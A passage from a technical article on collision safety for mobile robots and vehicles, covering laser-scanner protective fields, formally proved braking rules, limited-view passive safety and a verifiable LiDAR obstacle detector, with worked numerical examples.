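| 2.0 m/s | 2.40 m | 3.52 m | 2.50 m | 6.02 m |

The person's assumed speed affects the robot's speed limit more than any other number here. Some calculations for vehicles count only the vehicle's speed, on the assumption that a person recognises the danger and stands still. With a 3 m field, this robot could then drive at up to 2.2 m/s, but the limit is 1.1 m/s if the person keeps walking towards it.

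The allowance for measurement error is also easy to get wrong. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, describes a study of mistakes in setting these fields on transport vehicles. It shows that a scanner measures two perpendicular walls very imprecisely at the fringes, and tells engineers to add the supplement given in the manufacturer's instructions.

The protective field also needs the right shape. SICK warns that a scanner may miss a person standing in a gap between the field and a wall, and suggests closing the gap with a plate or fence. When a vehicle turns, the field needs to cover the floor its corners will sweep across.

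In doorways and narrow aisles, walls inside a long field would stop the robot. Many vehicles therefore switch to a shorter field when they slow down. The speed measurement then becomes part of the safety system, because a robot that drives at 2 m/s with the field for 0.5 m/s cannot stop in time.

### A machine-checked braking rule

The field formula covers a single stop, but Mitsch and colleagues prove a similar rule for a robot that keeps driving and choosing new paths. They model the robot as a hybrid program, which repeats a control step followed by up to ε seconds of continuous motion.

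In each control step, the robot has up to three options:

- brake at the rate b, which the model always allows;
- stay where it is, if it has already stopped;
- accelerate at the rate A along a new circular path, if the path passes a safety test.

The model leaves open which option the robot takes, and the proof covers every possible sequence of choices. To handle multiple obstacles, the model sets the obstacle position to an arbitrary value before each test. The proof must hold for every value, so it also holds for the nearest obstacle. A learned controller can make the choices too, provided that a run-time check enforces the safety test.

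The test is the cautious stopping rule introduced earlier, with ε as the reaction time. The distance to the obstacle must exceed

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v).

The formula is the sum of two distances. If the robot accelerates for the whole control period, it covers ε·v + A·ε²/2 and reaches the speed v + A·ε. Braking from that speed takes another (v + A·ε)²/(2b), which expands to v²/(2b) + (A/b)·(ε·v + A·ε²/2).

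For v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the required distance is 1 + 1.5 × 0.205 = 1.31 m. With the same values, S_M as Pilz gives it is only about 1.20 m, because it includes the extra ground covered during the response time but not the extra braking distance from the higher speed. A designer whose robot may be accelerating when the scanner responds should use the longer distance.

Mitsch and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera, a program that verifies each logical step. To keep the arithmetic manageable, they compare the required distance with the larger of the x and y differences between robot and obstacle. This makes the test stricter in diagonal directions. An obstacle 1.8 m away at 45° differs by only 1.27 m in each coordinate, so the robot in the example has to brake even though the obstacle is 49 cm farther away than required.

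For moving obstacles they prove passive safety, which allows a collision only when the robot is at rest. If obstacles move at up to V, the test adds

V·(ε + (v + A·ε)/b),

the distance an obstacle can cover before the robot stops. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s this adds 1.84 m, so the robot in the example needs 3.15 m. As in the field calculation, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the total.

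If the robot's measured position may be wrong by up to Δ, adding Δ to the required distance preserves passive safety. The model applies this error to the robot's position, but the test uses only the difference between the robot's and the obstacle's positions, so an equal error in the measured distance has the same effect. The added margin does not cover a dropped ray that hides an obstacle completely, because no useful Δ bounds that error.

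Weaker braking increases the required distance more than small measurement errors do. If a wet floor reduces braking from 2 to 1.6 m/s², the required distance rises from 1.31 m to 1.58 m. The proof leaves the braking rate b as a symbol, so it still holds for the lower value, but the robot must use that value in its test before it reaches the wet floor.

*SafeGuardPF* (Rodrigues da Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2016) uses the same logic to prove passive safety for a different controller, which steers as if obstacles repelled the robot. At each step, this controller needs only the robot's state relative to the closest obstacle point. The paper also reports running it on a wheeled Pioneer P3-AT robot.

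### What may enter from outside the view

The braking rule protects the robot only from obstacles it knows about. In a further proof, Mitsch and colleagues deal with the rest by dividing responsibility for avoiding collisions. The robot must avoid everything inside a sector in front of it and be able to stop before it leaves that sector. Anything approaching from outside the sector must avoid the robot.

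On a circular path of radius r, a robot with a viewing angle γ (in radians) can travel γ·r before it leaves the sector it observed. With a 90° view and a 1 m radius, this distance is 1.57 m. The robot in the example needs 1.31 m to stop, so it may take this curve. The arrangement works better in lanes than in an open hall, because others in a lane can tell which way a vehicle is facing.

*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) places imaginary obstacles at the edge of the robot's view, as Orzechowski and colleagues do, but lets them move in any direction at up to the maximum speed instead of relying on the good behaviour of others. The region known to be free therefore shrinks over time.

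In the field example, a robot drives at 1 m/s with a clear view of 3 m in every direction. It needs 1.2 s and 0.70 m to stop. By then the free region has shrunk to 3 − 1.92 = 1.08 m around the point where the robot took the scan, so it stops inside the region. At 1.5 m/s it needs 1.7 s and 1.43 m, but the free region has by then shrunk to 0.28 m, so the robot may stop outside it.

Bouraine and colleagues call a state a braking inevitable collision state if every way of braking leads to a collision before the robot stops. At each step, their navigation program samples commands and keeps those that avoid a collision during the step and leave the robot able to brake safely afterwards. The sample always includes the next command of a braking manoeuvre it has already found to be safe, so a robot that starts at rest always has a permitted command.

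The program can save time by testing only some of the possible braking manoeuvres. In one example with a simulated car, it tests nine, all with full braking but different steering. Skipping manoeuvres may cause the program to reject a safe state but never to accept an unsafe one. The program also only needs to look ahead to the end of the longest manoeuvre.

Avoiding every collision forever would require knowledge of the distant future, so Bouraine and colleagues guarantee only passive safety, on the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing". Derajić pursues the harder goal of avoiding every collision, using neural networks trained in advance on Hamilton-Jacobi solutions for representative environments. *Collision avoidance for mobile robots with limited sensing and limited information* studies static and passive safety for robots with limited sensor range and blind spots between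 sensors.

### A detector simple enough to analyse

A planar scanner on a level floor can treat every echo inside its field as an obstacle, because its rays run parallel to the floor. The LiDAR on a car's roof also measures the road, so software has to separate the road from the obstacles, usually with a large neural network. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses an older program called Depth Clustering, which uses only geometry.

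They argue that a safety system does not need to know what an obstacle is, because the car must stay out of all occupied space to avoid a collision, whether the obstacle is a lorry or a pedestrian. Classification can even do harm. In the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the test vehicle's perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

The LiDAR fires a vertical column of beams in each direction. Depth Clustering starts from the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground, and works upwards. It calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points. If the slope changes by more than 10°, it marks the upper point, and all points above it, as an obstacle. This threshold is above 8°, the steepest road gradient that Bansal and colleagues consider.

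They prove that the program detects an upright obstacle on flat ground exactly when one of two conditions holds:

- at least two neighbouring beams hit the obstacle;
- one beam hits it, and the line from the last ground point to that hit is steeper than 10°.

Two hits are always enough because the line between them is vertical. The slope rises from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more.

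One hit on an obstacle may not be enough to detect it. Suppose a LiDAR 2.18 m above the road has beams 0.32° apart, one beam hits the road 20 m away, and an obstacle stands at 20.5 m. At that distance, the next beam is 6 cm above the road and the one after it is 17.7 cm above. If the obstacle is 15 cm high, only the lower of these two beams hits it. The line from the road point to this hit rises 6 cm over 50 cm, a slope of about 7°, so the program takes the obstacle for road. If the obstacle is 18 cm high, both beams hit it and the program detects it.

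Bansal and colleagues calculate the minimum obstacle height for the 64-beam roof LiDAR in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings. It stays below 0.5 m at every distance up to the 75 m range, even for surfaces leaning at 60° and for obstacles whose lower edge is 27 cm above the road, like the body of a car.

The theorem has three conditions. Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a usable echo. The obstacle must be wide enough for a column of beams to hit it, about 18 cm at 75 m. And at least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The theorem therefore doesn't cover obstacles within 6.7 m of this LiDAR, and the car needs other sensors there. Rain, fog and highly reflective, dark or transparent surfaces can violate the first condition, so the theorem does not solve the problem of dropped rays.

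To check the program on real data, Bansal and colleagues randomly chose 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo recordings.

| Obstacles | Number |
|---|---|
| Labelled in the recordings | 98,224 |
| Beyond the minimum distance | 93,030 |
| At risk of a collision | 7,565 |
| Detected, by the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Left for manual review | 163 |
| Missed, after manual review | 0 |

In 153 of the 163 cases, the label was misplaced or larger than the real obstacle. The other ten came from successive frames of a single vehicle that the program had split into two boxes. If all 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would put the true miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence. But the same obstacles appear in many frames, so the evidence is weaker.

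A detection counted even if the program overestimated the distance by up to 10 cm plus 5%, so an obstacle that appears 75 m away may be only 71 m away. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², a car can stop within 71 m at speeds up to about 24 m/s (87 km/h). This limit is far above the speeds in the field table, but it applies only to stationary obstacles that meet the theorem's conditions.

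*Perception Simplex* (2022) builds the detector into a safety layer that works alongside the car's main perception system. The paper analyzes only the separation of ground from obstacles. It does not analyze the steps that remove false detections and draw boundaries around individual obstacles, so it gives no upper limit on how often the car might brake unnecessarily.

### Where a protective stop is enough

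For a slow wheeled robot indoors, the separate scanner has a clear advantage over the proofs in earlier sections because it needs no floor plan, no model of the learned controller and no recordings of perception errors. The safety argument still holds after the network is retrained, as long as the robot's top speed and brakes stay the same. The scanner also depends on reflected light, but its maker has tested it with specified objects, whereas the racing car's proof assumed ideal rays.

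The scanner covers only a single plane, which is a serious limitation. If it scans 20 cm above the floor, it can detect a table's legs but not its top, and a tall robot may fit between the legs and hit the tabletop. It can also miss a raised forklift fork or the arm of someone lying on the floor. IEC 61496-3 also covers devices with three-dimensional zones, which can detect some of what a single plane misses.

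False stops are harmless to bystanders but can make a robot useless. If dust triggers one scan in a million and the scanner makes 40 scans a second, the robot stops needlessly about every seven hours. Requiring two successive scans to agree would make such stops much rarer if the errors are independent, but a cloud of dust that stays in the field would still stop the robot. Waiting for the second scan would also add 25 milliseconds to the response time, so the field would have to be about 6.5 cm longer for a robot driving at 1 m/s towards a walking person.

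This approach assumes that a stopped robot is safe. A two-legged robot in the middle of a step may fall if its joints lock or lose power, and ISO 13855 does not cover the risk of machines falling under gravity. The robot would need time to take another step and regain its balance, and the scanner's protective field would have to cover the ground where it might land.

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Bouraine and colleagues mention circling as its equivalent of braking. Their guarantee does not carry over directly, because the region known to be free keeps shrinking until nothing is left. Braking ends after a few seconds, but a plane that keeps circling would need new observations to show that its path is still clear.

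In fast traffic, a vehicle that stops can cause a collision. A driver approaching at 30 m/s, who takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs 105 m to stop. The stricter version of passive safety that Mitsch and colleagues prove would require the robot to leave that much room. If the robot stops only 60 m ahead of the car, it meets the ordinary definition of passive safety, but the car will hit the robot unless the driver can steer around it.
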